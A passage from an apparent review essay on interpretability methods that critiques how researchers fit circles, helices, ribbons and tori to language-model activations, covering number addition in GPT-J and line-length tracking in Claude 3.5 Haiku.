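Setting b = t₇ − Ax₇ gives Axᵢ + b = tᵢ for all seven days. This works for any targets tᵢ, so a line, a circle and a shuffled circle all fit the centroids perfectly.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with three centroids in a plane, for example morning at (0, 0), afternoon at (1, 0) and evening at (0, 1). If u and v are the coordinates, the projection u + 2v sends the centroids to 0, 1 and 2, in the order of the day. The projection 2u + v sends them to 0, 2 and 1, with evening between morning and afternoon. The same three centroids therefore fit a line perfectly in either order.

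We should expect a few points in thousands of dimensions to be affinely independent. Such points form a simplex, the family of figures that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. Earlier research had reported that categories such as animals form simplices in language models. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* found that random sets of unrelated concepts do too, and described such results as trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

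This freedom affects how much evidence a neat plot provides. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the interesting fact about the weekday circle is that the days are in order. Engels and colleagues plotted the days along the directions of greatest variation, which are found without using the calendar, so the order was a discovery. SMDS uses the labels to choose its directions, and when there are few values, it can create the order itself.

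With real activations, the shapes do not tie exactly, because individual prompts scatter around their centroids. If a shape relies on a direction in which the centroids barely differ, the map has to magnify that direction, which also magnifies the noise. A shape may therefore lead slightly only because it needed less magnification, which is a much weaker fact about the activations than that the values form a circle.

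### Holding out values instead of prompts

Testing on held-out prompts doesn't remove this freedom. Suppose a researcher fits a circle with the days in shuffled order to 90 percent of the weekday prompts and tests it on the rest. A held-out prompt about Monday has an activation near the Monday centroid, so the map sends it close to Monday's target, wherever that target is. More prompts about the same seven days would not separate the shapes' scores either.

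*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) makes a related argument about matching features between two systems. If two features respond identically to every input of a certain kind, more inputs of that kind cannot distinguish them, so the researcher needs a different kind of input. The paper presents this as an untested extension of its work on perception.

For weekdays, a flat circle and seven equally distant centroids both fit perfectly when the map can use all seven days. The researcher can tell them apart by fitting the map to six centroids and checking where it sends the seventh. If the days form a flat circle, the map puts the missing day exactly in its place. If the centroids are all equally far apart, the six known days contain no information about where the seventh belongs, and the smallest map that fits them sends it to the average of their targets. On a circle of radius 1, that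 average is 1/6 beyond the centre, on the opposite side from the day's correct position, so the error is 7/6.

Tiblias and colleagues held out prompts and do not describe grouping them by value. All four seasons are in the training data. The duration questions use only 35 different expressions, so nearly all of the common ones will be there too. Dates are a partial exception because the analysis used at most 500 activations per model and question, spread over 365 possible dates. If the dates were evenly distributed, about 29 percent of held-out prompts would name a date missing from the 450 training prompts.

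That makes the dates a better test than the seasons, but still an easy one. A held-out date such as 14 May usually has 13 or 15 May in the training data, so any shape that changes gradually from day to day will place it about right. The circle and the semicircle differ most at New Year, so a harder test would hold out all of December and January. If the activations form a flat ring, a map fitted to the other ten months should still put 31 December beside 1 January, whereas a semicircle has them at opposite ends.

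### Fitting from label to activation

A researcher can also reverse the fit and predict the activations from the label. For a weekly circle, the formula adds a constant, a cosine and a sine, each multiplied by a fitted vector. SMDS can ignore every direction that doesn't suit the shape, but this formula has to account for all the differences between the centroids with only three vectors, so it can fit poorly. On random centroids, it explains only a third of the variance on average. The fit also depends on the order of the days. If the centroids form a perfect circle in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, the calendar formula explains none of their variance.

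The formula is restricted only while it has fewer basis functions than there are values. Adding a sine–cosine pair with two cycles per week raises the average for random centroids to two thirds. Adding a third pair, with three cycles, raises it to 100 percent, because a constant and three sine–cosine pairs are seven independent functions, which can reproduce any seven centroids exactly. With all seven functions, the formula fits a line, a set of clusters and a shuffled circle equally well, and its fitting propensity is at its maximum.

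Predicting activations from labels can also be too strict a test. Weekdays might form a perfect circle in one plane while Saturday and Sunday differ from the other days along many further directions. The circle would then explain little of the total variance, even if it were the only part the network used for calendar arithmetic. A poor fit is evidence against the circle being most of the representation, but not against a circle existing in some subspace. Researchers who fit helices to numbers also predict activations from labels, usually after reducing the activations to fewer dimensions, so their results depend on which directions they keep and how many waves they include.

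## Numbers: helix, circle, ribbon or torus

The best-known shape fitted from labels to activations is a helix for whole numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported it in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also showed that GPT-J can add using activations computed from the helix formula instead of from the text. Kumar and colleagues later compared six named shapes in the same three models and found strong support only for ribbons and tori. Both results depend on which rival shapes the researchers included and how they scored them.

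### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent of them correctly and Llama 98.0 percent.

The researchers looked for a candidate shape by running GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and examining the activations after its first layer. For numbers up to 99, the position along the direction of greatest variation increased almost linearly with the number. They also applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it tracks the last digit. A wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

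Their helix formula combines the line with the waves:

h(a) = C·B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

Here h(a) is the activation at the token for the number a, and C is a matrix with one fitted vector for each function in B(a). A single period gives an ordinary helix. The main version has four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100) and nine functions. Only eight affect the fit, because the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations to the 100 directions of greatest variation and found C by linear regression.

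### Patching in a fitted number

A good fit would not show that GPT-J uses the helix, so they patched the fitted activations into the network:

1. Choose a clean prompt, such as 23 + 45, and a corrupted one with a different first number, such as 71 + 45.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit of the clean answer, 68.
3. Run it again, but in one layer overwrite the activation at the token for 71 with the activation that the formula gives for 23.
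4. Record how much the logit of 68 rises.

They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with four alternatives. The full patch inserts the real activation for 23. The PCA (principal component analysis) patch keeps only the part of that activation that lies along the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The circle is the helix formula without the linear term, and the polynomial uses the powers of a from 1 to 9. The table gives each patch's highest score in any layer of GPT-J.

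| Task | Full patch | Helix | Circle | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 (odd or even) | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

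The most informative comparison for addition is between the helix and the polynomial. Both use the same number of functions and change smoothly with a, but a polynomial of degree nine can't rise and fall ten times between 0 and 99. The helix scored more than twice as high, which is good evidence that addition in GPT-J depends on something that repeats at least every ten numbers.

The PCA patch is a tougher baseline because it keeps part of the real activation, whereas the helix predicts the activation from the number alone. The helix still did better on addition, but PCA did better on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the helix may miss some of the structure these tasks need. Even on addition, beating PCA doesn't show that the helix is the best nine-dimensional description, because the directions of greatest variation need not be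 the ones the network uses.

The score counts only the logit of the correct answer, so a patch that also raised the logits of wrong answers by the same amount would score just as well. A higher score does not always mean a closer match to the real activation. On the odd-or-even task, the helix scored 1.11 and the real activation scored 0.98.

### Helix or circle?

For addition, the helix recovered 86 percent of the full patch's effect and the circle 82 percent, a difference of 0.38 logits. If that difference varied across prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 2 logits, its standard error over 100 pairs would be 0.2, and the gap would be only borderline significant. But the helix also led by a similar margin on four of the other five tasks, which suggests that the linear term contributes something.

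The gap is small partly because the circle formula can already reproduce much of a straight line. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the correlation between a and sin(2πa/100) is −0.78, so this sine alone can reproduce 61 percent of the line's variance. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed the same overlap in their fitted vectors, which were mostly perpendicular except for those of the line and this sine.

The two formulas differ most at the ends of the range. Every wave in the circle formula puts 99 one step before 0, while the linear term in the helix formula places them far apart. Comparing the formulas only on numbers near 0 and near 99 would therefore test the linear term better than averaging over all numbers.

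### The choice of periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the peaks in the spectrum. They added 100 because that wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. For helices with fewer than four periods, they tried every combination (four with one period, six with two and four with three) and reported the highest average patching score. The PCA and polynomial baselines involved no such selection, so the comparison slightly favours the smaller helices. The helices in the table use all four periods, so they don't have this advantage. Choosing the periods on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another would remove it for the smaller helices.

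Peaks in a spectrum are weak evidence without the patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a peak at period 2 when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could recover the last digit only from the transformer.

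An example in their proof shows how this can happen. It places each number 10m + r, where r is the last digit, at position r + m on a line. The numbers 3, 12, 21 and 30 are then all at position 3, so a linear probe can't reliably recover the last digit. Yet the signal at period 10 is exactly as strong as if every number were at position r, because it depends only on the average position of the numbers ending in each digit.

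Period 100 is the least certain of the four periods. The numbers 0 to 99 go round the circle only once, so the wave never repeats in the data, and GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. A smooth trend can also look like a slow wave, so the period-100 "circle" may be only a bend in the number line. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", sinusoidal patterns that PCA produces from smooth data with no oscillation, in which the slowest waves explain the most variance. The slower waves were generally larger in the helix fit too, and Kantamneni and Tegmark said they were cautious about slow waves.

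Three controls tested the helix fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect when patched in, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit any arrangement. But any formula that changes smoothly would also have no effect here, because shuffling separates neighbouring numbers. In the second control, a helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still beat PCA when patched in for the rest. In the third, a helix of period 100 was fitted to all numbers that don't end in 3. The held-out numbers 3, 13, …, 93 each fell roughly between their neighbours, as they would on any smooth curve.

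### Digits, lines and neurons

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed a different geometry, in which each digit has its own circle of ten positions. They trained circular probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes recovered every digit for 91 percent of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20 percent.

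Levy and Geva also flipped an activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should change that digit by five, for example turning 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the expected number in only 10 to 15 percent of cases, though about half of the answers were close. Levy and Geva accepted that the network might hold several redundant representations of a number.

This account and the helix both include a circle of period 10 for the last digit, but they differ on the tens digit. On a circle for the tens digit, 30 and 39 share a point and 40 is a tenth of a turn away, whereas on a circle of period 100, 39 and 40 are neighbours and 30 is further away. A global fit would barely separate the two, because a smooth wave of period 100 explains 97 percent of the variance of the stepped wave that the tens digit produces. A better test would be to compare the distance from 39 to 40 with the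 distance from 38 to 39, after removing the effect of the last digit.

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argued for a line. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number in Llama 2 and Mistral. The predictions correlated highly with the true values but came within 1 percent of the number less than half the time. Pushing activations along the probe's direction made the model answer with a larger number in up to 73 percent of cases. This shows that the direction affects magnitude, though any larger answer counted as a success, regardless of the size of the increase.

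A close fit to a line isn't precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997. The remaining 0.3 percent of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, since the numbers have a standard deviation of 29. When they added numbers by adding positions on this line, they got fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 percent right.

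Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at single neurons and found a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those answers. They assigned 91 percent of the most important neurons to such simple rules, and they report similar results for Pythia and GPT-J.

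A network could contain both a helix and a bag of heuristics, because a neuron that responds to a range of numbers or to a last digit may get its input from the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of the same four periods as the helix, the network kept about three quarters of its performance. The two accounts differ on whether GPT-J follows one general procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it combines the helices of a and b by a trigonometric identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step in the network.

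The shape can also depend on where researchers look. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-4B as it wrote each digit of a long sum. They found ten clusters, one for each output digit, with threads between them for different carries.

### Comparing shapes by evidence

Kumar and colleagues read all their activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They studied 51 concepts in two-digit addition and 57 in multiplication, including digits, carries, partial products and column sums. With three models, five layers and three ways of preprocessing the activations, the 108 concepts give 4,860 cases. Each case goes through four stages:

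1. Find the directions in which the centroids of the concept's values differ more than they do when labels are shuffled. These directions form the probe subspace, which typically has nine dimensions.
2. Fit several shapes inside the subspace and compare their evidence.
3. Remove related concepts from the activations and compare the evidence again.
4. Ablate the directions that the shape occupies and measure the effect on the answer.

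In the second stage, the model for each problem is z = Wᵀφ(v) + ε. The vector z contains the problem's coordinates in the probe subspace, v is the concept's value, φ(v) is a list of functions that defines the shape, W contains the fitted weights, and ε is normally distributed noise. The evidence is the probability of all the coordinates, averaged over a normal prior for the weights. Kumar and colleagues measure differences in the natural logarithm of the evidence, in units called nats.

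The table lists their candidates. In the formulas, s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω is 2π divided by the period. The last column is calculated for a concept with ten values, such as a digit, whose centroids are in random positions.

| Shape | Functions besides a constant | Average variance explained among ten random centroids |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth baseline | s, s², s³ | 33% |
| Line | s | 11% |
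| Circle | cos ωv, sin ωv | 22% |
| Helix | cos ωv, sin ωv, s | 33% |
| Circle with a slight fixed change in radius | three functions | 33% |
| Torus | cos ω₁v, sin ω₁v, cos ω₂v, sin ω₂v | 44% |
| Ribbon | cos ωv, sin ωv, s, s·cos ωv, s·sin ωv | 56% |

The helix and the circle are special cases of the ribbon. The ribbon's last two functions let the radius grow or shrink steadily with the value. If their weights are zero, the radius is constant and the ribbon is a helix. If the weight of s is also zero, it is a circle. With the same period, the best-fitting ribbon therefore fits the data at least as well as the best-fitting helix, so the comparison depends on how heavily the evidence penalises the two extra functions.

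The name "torus" can mislead because both angles depend on the same value v, so the values trace a single curve on the torus instead of covering its surface. For a digit with periods 10 and 5, the curve closes after ten steps, forming a loop that does not lie in a single plane. A better fit for the torus therefore shows that one wave was not enough, but it does not show that the network tracks two independent angles.

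Kumar and colleagues select a shape only if it beats the smooth baseline by at least 5 nats (a Bayes factor of about 150), or by 10 nats if the concept has six or fewer values. They call a shape "strongly supported" only if it also beats the runner-up by the same margin, after an allowance for uncertainty about the period, and passes checks on prediction error and stability. In all 338 strongly supported comparisons, the selected shape was a ribbon or a torus. Of the 1,457 cases where they fitted the shapes, the ribbon had the highest evidence in 1,208, the torus in 230, the baseline in 13, the circle in four and the helix in two. The cases are not independent, since the same concept recurs in several layers and under different preprocessing.

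This is weaker evidence against Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix than it appears, because their helix has four periods and the one on the list has only one. Kumar and colleagues themselves regard the ribbon and the torus as refinements of the earlier account. They suggest that the radius may change because activations at the equals sign have started turning towards the answer's output vector.

### What a large evidence gap measures

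An evidence gap depends on the amount of data as well as on the shape. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the ribbon's two extra functions reduce the residual variance by 0.5 percent compared with the helix. With N problems and r coordinates, the log-likelihood improves by

(Nr/2) · ln(1/0.995).

Each of the two functions needs a weight in each coordinate, so with nine coordinates the ribbon has 18 extra parameters. Their BIC penalty is (18/2) · ln N nats.

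| Problems | Gain in nats | BIC penalty in nats | Net support for the ribbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 62 | −40 |
| 3,000 | 68 | 72 | −4 |
| 10,000 | 226 | 83 | 143 |

The geometry is the same in every row, but a researcher with 1,000 problems would conclude that the helix is clearly better, and with 10,000 would choose the ribbon by far more than the threshold of 5 nats. A reduction of 0.5 percent corresponds to moving each centroid, in each coordinate, by about 7 percent of the spread of the individual activations around it.

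Whether that is a small change depends on how far apart the centroids are. If differences between the values make up a fifth of the variance in the nine coordinates, the extra functions account for about 2 percent of those differences, and a plot of the ribbon would look much like a helix. If they make up only 1 percent, the extra functions account for half of the differences, and the ribbon would be a substantially different shape. It would therefore be useful to report the share of variance among the centroids that each shape explains alongside the evidence.

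Some of the gaps are too large to dismiss in this way. For the main concepts, the median gap between a strongly supported shape and the smooth baseline was 10,866 nats. With nine coordinates and the 8,415 sums that GPT-J answered correctly, a gap of that size would mean roughly a quarter less residual variance. That is good evidence for some periodic structure, but it doesn't settle whether the shape is a ribbon or a helix, because the winner needs only a small lead over the runner-up. The check on prediction error doesn't set a minimum difference either, since it accepts a winner whose error on held-out problems is up to 10 percent higher than the best alternative's.

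Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps depend on the number of problems and coordinates, and they compare gaps only within a case. This prevents a concept with more data from seeming to have a better-defined shape than another, but a larger sample can still turn a slight difference between two shapes into a decisive one.

### The candidate list, the noise and the prior

The evidence can rank only the shapes on the list, which does not include separate clusters. Suppose a network stored the ten digits at ten random points. A ribbon would explain 56 percent of the variance among them on average, and a helix 33 percent (last column of the table of shapes). If the differences between digits made up a fifth of the total variance, the ribbon would lead the helix by about 2,000 nats with 10,000 problems, even though neither shape was right.

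The two shapes that won every strongly supported comparison also have the most functions. This resembles the bifactor model's success on data that another model generated. The resemblance doesn't show that the ribbons are artefacts, and the formulas have much less freedom for concepts with a hundred values. But Kumar and colleagues could run their whole procedure on random centroids, as Preacher did with random correlations, to find out how often it produces a strongly supported ribbon. Their existing permutation control measures the lead over the smooth baseline and the correlation between the shape and the values, so it doesn't directly test the ribbon against the helix.

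Evidence can also strongly favour one of two shapes when both are equally wrong. Suppose they have the same average log-likelihood per problem, but the difference varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Over 10,000 problems, the total difference has a standard deviation of 50 nats, so one shape will lead by more than 5 nats about 92 percent of the time. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) describes this behaviour in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, where Bayesian comparison of nearly equally wrong models favours one of them with high confidence. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience. Vuong's test would help because it compares the total difference with its standard error.

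The noise model determines how much each error lowers a shape's score. Kumar and colleagues give every value its own spread but assume the spread is equal in all directions. Suppose the true noise variance is 1.9 in one coordinate and 0.1 in another, so the average is 1. Under the equal-spread assumption, a shape that misplaces a centroid by 0.3 loses 0.045 nats per problem in either coordinate. With the true variances, it would lose 0.024 in the noisy coordinate and 0.45 in the quiet one. The assumption could therefore give a shape that is accurate where the noise is low a worse score than one that is accurate where the noise is high. Estimating a full covariance matrix for the noise would show whether the ranking changes.

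The prior matters less. Increasing the prior variance of the weights a hundredfold lowers the log evidence by about 2.3 nats for each well-determined weight, so the ribbon's 18 extra weights would lower it by another 41. That could reverse a close comparison but not a lead of thousands of nats. Kumar and colleagues also call a shape strongly supported only if it stays ahead at prior variances of 0.1, 1 and 10.

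### Owned and inherited shapes

The third stage tests whether a shape belongs to the concept or comes from a related one. Before running any experiment, Kumar and colleagues listed the related concepts for 46 of the 108 concepts, such as a and b for the sum a + b. They project the subspaces of the related concepts out of the activations and refit the shapes with the same noise and periods. If the selected shape's lead over the smooth baseline grows, they classify the shape as owned by the concept. Otherwise, they classify it as inherited. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19 percent) were owned and 1,077 were inherited.

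Some of these results follow from arithmetic. In multiplication, the last digit of the answer depends only on the product of the two last digits, so its centroids are weighted averages of the centroids for that product. As Kumar and colleagues expected, all 30 cases for this digit were inherited. Across both tasks, none of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries were classed as owned.

The sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's layer 20 is the best example of an owned shape. Its ribbon led the baseline by 29,580 nats. Removing the subspaces of the two digits took away 70 percent of the variance in the sum's coordinates, but the ribbon's lead rose to 55,758 nats. This suggests that GPT-J represents the sum in addition to the digits themselves.

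A shape can count as "inherited" and still be present after the related concepts are removed. Suppose the removed directions contribute 3,000 nats to a ribbon's lead over the baseline and the remaining directions contribute 2,000. The lead falls from 5,000 to 2,000, so the ribbon counts as inherited, although 2,000 nats would still be decisive. If the removed directions had instead reduced the lead by 3,000 nats and the remaining ones had contributed 5,000, the lead would have risen from 2,000 to 5,000 and the ribbon would have counted as owned. The verdict can therefore depend more on the shape of what was removed than on the shape of what is left. A count of the shapes that still pass the second stage after the removal would be easier to interpret.

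Kumar and colleagues also note that removing a related concept can remove directions that belong to the concept under study, which makes an owned shape look inherited. They add that a shape inherited from a concept missing from the list can look owned.

### Ablating the shape

In the last stage, Kumar and colleagues compare the effect of ablating the whole probe subspace with that of ablating only the five or fewer directions that the selected shape occupies. Ablating the probe subspace lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points, and ablating only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7, or 61 percent as much. This share ranged from 32 percent for addition in Llama to 70 percent for addition in GPT-J. It also varied between layers. For the main addition concepts in Llama's layer 28, ablating the probe subspace lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, and ablating the shape's directions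 lowered it by only 0.2.

As a control, they ablated five random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and subtracted the average effect. They counted a shape as causally active if ablating it changed the logit of the correct answer by at least 0.5 more than the random ablations did. By this standard, 41 percent of owned shapes and 42 percent of inherited ones were active, so knowing whether a shape is owned or inherited barely helps predict whether the answer depends on it.

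Ablating random subspaces is a weak control. Five random directions out of 4,096 contain on average about 0.1 percent of an activation's squared length, so removing them changes very little. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the control matches the number of dimensions but not the variance they contain, and it can't rule out a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. A harder test, modeled on the PCA baseline of Kantamneni and Tegmark, would ablate the five directions of greatest variance among the centroids. If that did as much damage as ablating the ribbon's directions, the 61 percent would show only that a few large directions matter, not which curve the values follow within them.

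Of the 46 cases that passed all four stages, 37 are ribbons and nine are tori. Many are the same finding under different preprocessing, so the 46 cases cover 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. Five of these combinations passed under all three kinds of preprocessing.

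## Character counts in a line: one curve or many features

Two accounts of a representation can seem to conflict even when they imply the same activations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They described the same activations both as one continuous curve and as ten features, each responding to a range of counts.

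### Breaking lines at the right width

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a limited line width. A model that continues such a text has to predict a newline when the next word doesn't fit. It reads tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the length of the current line, the usual line width and the length of the next word. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a newline.

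Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe predicted the character count from early activations with an R² of 0.985, but the mean activations for counts 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance in these means.

The best six directions would capture only about 4 percent of the variance if the 150 centroids pointed in unrelated directions, but about 91 percent if each centroid were a small random step from the last. The reported figure therefore shows that neighbouring counts have similar activations, but is only weak evidence for a particular curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gap in Llama 3.1 8B, where three directions captured 96.8 percent of the variance, compared with about 83 percent for a random path.

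Two interventions showed that Claude uses this information. Ablating the subspace substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a newline. Gurnee and colleagues also subtracted the centroid for 42 characters from the activations in the "aluminum" prompt and added the centroid for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part.

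### Ten features

The features come from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A standard version computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c,

where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣz. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features.

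Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of ten million features and found ten whose average strength varied smoothly with the character count. One responded to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. At most counts, two features were active at once. The ten features alone reproduced the curve of centroids closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

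These features rise and then fall, which is evidence against a straight line. The quantity inside the ReLU is linear in the activation, so along a straight line it can only keep rising, keep falling or stay constant. Along a circle it rises and falls, and the ReLU keeps only the part around the peak that is above zero.

### Turning one curve to meet another

Attention heads, the units that carry out attention, build the curve and compare it with the line width:

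1. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number and length of the tokens since the last newline. Each head's output varies along nearly a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, so their sum curves. These heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.
2. At each newline, the model stores the width of the line that has just ended on a second curve.
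3. A "boundary head" transforms the count with its query matrix and the width with its key matrix. Before this step, the cosine similarity between the probe directions for counts and widths is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full.
4. Several boundary heads use different offsets. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of their outputs distinguishes the two.
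5. Later in the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, it predicted newlines with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91.

A simplified version shows why curvature helps in the third step. Each count i and each width k lies on a circle with 150 positions, and the query matrix rotates the counts forward by eight. The inner product is then cos(2π(i + 8 − k)/150). For a width of 50, it reaches its maximum of 1 at 42 characters but is still 0.60 at 20. Adding a second circle, on which the points move three times as fast, and averaging the two inner products keeps the value at 1 at 42 characters but lowers it to −0.16 at 20. Extra dimensions thus let the head detect the end of the line more precisely.

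If counts and widths each varied only in length along one direction, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep growing with the count and have no peak near the end of the line. But other mechanisms can compare numbers without a curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen 2.5 7B compares numbers mainly along straight directions, although its activations also contain curved geometry.

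### When the descriptions disagree

If the ten features reconstructed the count information exactly, a researcher could translate any statement about the curve into one about feature strengths, and back. Because both would describe the same activations exactly, they would also predict the same experimental results, unlike the chain and the fork in the exercise survey, which fit equally well but predict different results.

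The descriptions conflict if "a family of features" means that the network has ten separate detectors and treats all counts within a detector's range alike.

| Test | Ten separate detectors | One continuous curve | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a count between two feature peaks | Each token is at one peak or the other | Each token is in between | Two features are active together, but most of the evidence consists of averages |
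| Remove one feature | Damage stays within its range | The activation leaves the curve, and damage may spread | The reported ablations removed whole subspaces |
| Move along the curve | Predictions change only between ranges | The point of change shifts with the length of the next word | The sweep of counts used one prompt |

The first test is easier here than for weekdays, because 150 counts leave much smaller gaps than seven days do. Averages can still hide small clusters, though. Probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by five characters, so individual tokens scatter around the centroids. Plotting single activations for counts of 45 to 55 would show whether they spread along the curve or gather at the peaks.

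The effect of removing a feature depends on how it is removed. Projecting out its direction can damage counts far outside its range. On a circle, for example, removing the direction at 0 degrees also erases the point at 180 degrees, where the feature is never active. Subtracting the feature's current contribution changes nothing when the feature is inactive, so local damage after a subtraction wouldn't show that the detector is separate.

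For the third test, a researcher would repeat the sweep with next words of different lengths. If the network represents a continuous count, it should break the line one character earlier for each extra letter in the next word. If it has separate detectors, it should break the line at the same point for several word lengths.

Steering in a straight line between two points on a curve takes the activations off the curve. Halfway between two points a quarter-turn apart on a circle, the straight path is at only 71 percent of the radius. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in another task, where a model's activations encoded the mean of a distribution. Following the curve kept the model's predictions much closer to the intended distribution. This supports a curve in that task, but a researcher could produce the same path by adjusting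 several features together.

### How much the exact shape matters

Todd and colleagues tested whether a neater helix improves line-breaking in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy of the model to move its activations towards an ideal helix, without training it on the correct newlines, and fine-tuned another copy on the newlines themselves.

| Version of Llama | Variance explained by an ideal helix | Average error in characters |
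|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 13.5 |
| Trained on newlines | 73% | 4.6 |
| Trained towards the helix | 93% | 7.3 |

Training towards the helix helped, but the version with the neatest helix was not the best at breaking lines. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, the error fell no further than 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes outside those coordinates.

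T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reproduces the curve in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and reports a fitted period of about 155 characters on text wrapped at 150. As with the period of 100 in the number helix, the wave never repeats within the data, so the period may only reflect the range of counts. This is another reason for caution about the curve's shape. Repeating the analysis with wider lines would show whether the period stays at 155.

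### Features made by the tool

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as "dual lenses on the same underlying object". They say the features made the discovery possible, since their first attempts with probes and patches failed. But explaining a boundary head with features requires many weights between count features and width features, while explaining it with the curve requires only a rotation. They call this unnecessary detail a "complexity tax".

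A serious objection is that a sparse autoencoder may divide a smooth curve into ranges even if the network doesn't. Suppose activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and an ideal encoder reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest feature directions. With four evenly spaced features, the strengths add up to 1.27 on average. With eight they add up to 1.05, and with 24 to 1.01. The reconstruction is perfect each time, so the only gain from using more features is a lower sparsity penalty.

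In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on a circle and found that the autoencoders kept lowering their loss by covering it with dozens of features. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the features did not cover the shape in this way. The paper leaves open which case is closer to real networks.

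Gurnee and colleagues reply that dictionaries of three sizes gave very similar ranges in Claude, which suggests that this division is "in some sense canonical". This is good evidence that the ranges don't simply become narrower as the dictionary grows, but the agreement could come from the encoder and training objective that the dictionaries share. Some features also split in another way, covering the same counts but responding differently to the line width.

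The choice of encoder can also change which features a researcher finds in the same activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU feature responds on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can isolate. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, suits concepts that differ in direction and need the same number of dimensions.

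### Several autoencoders, one geometry

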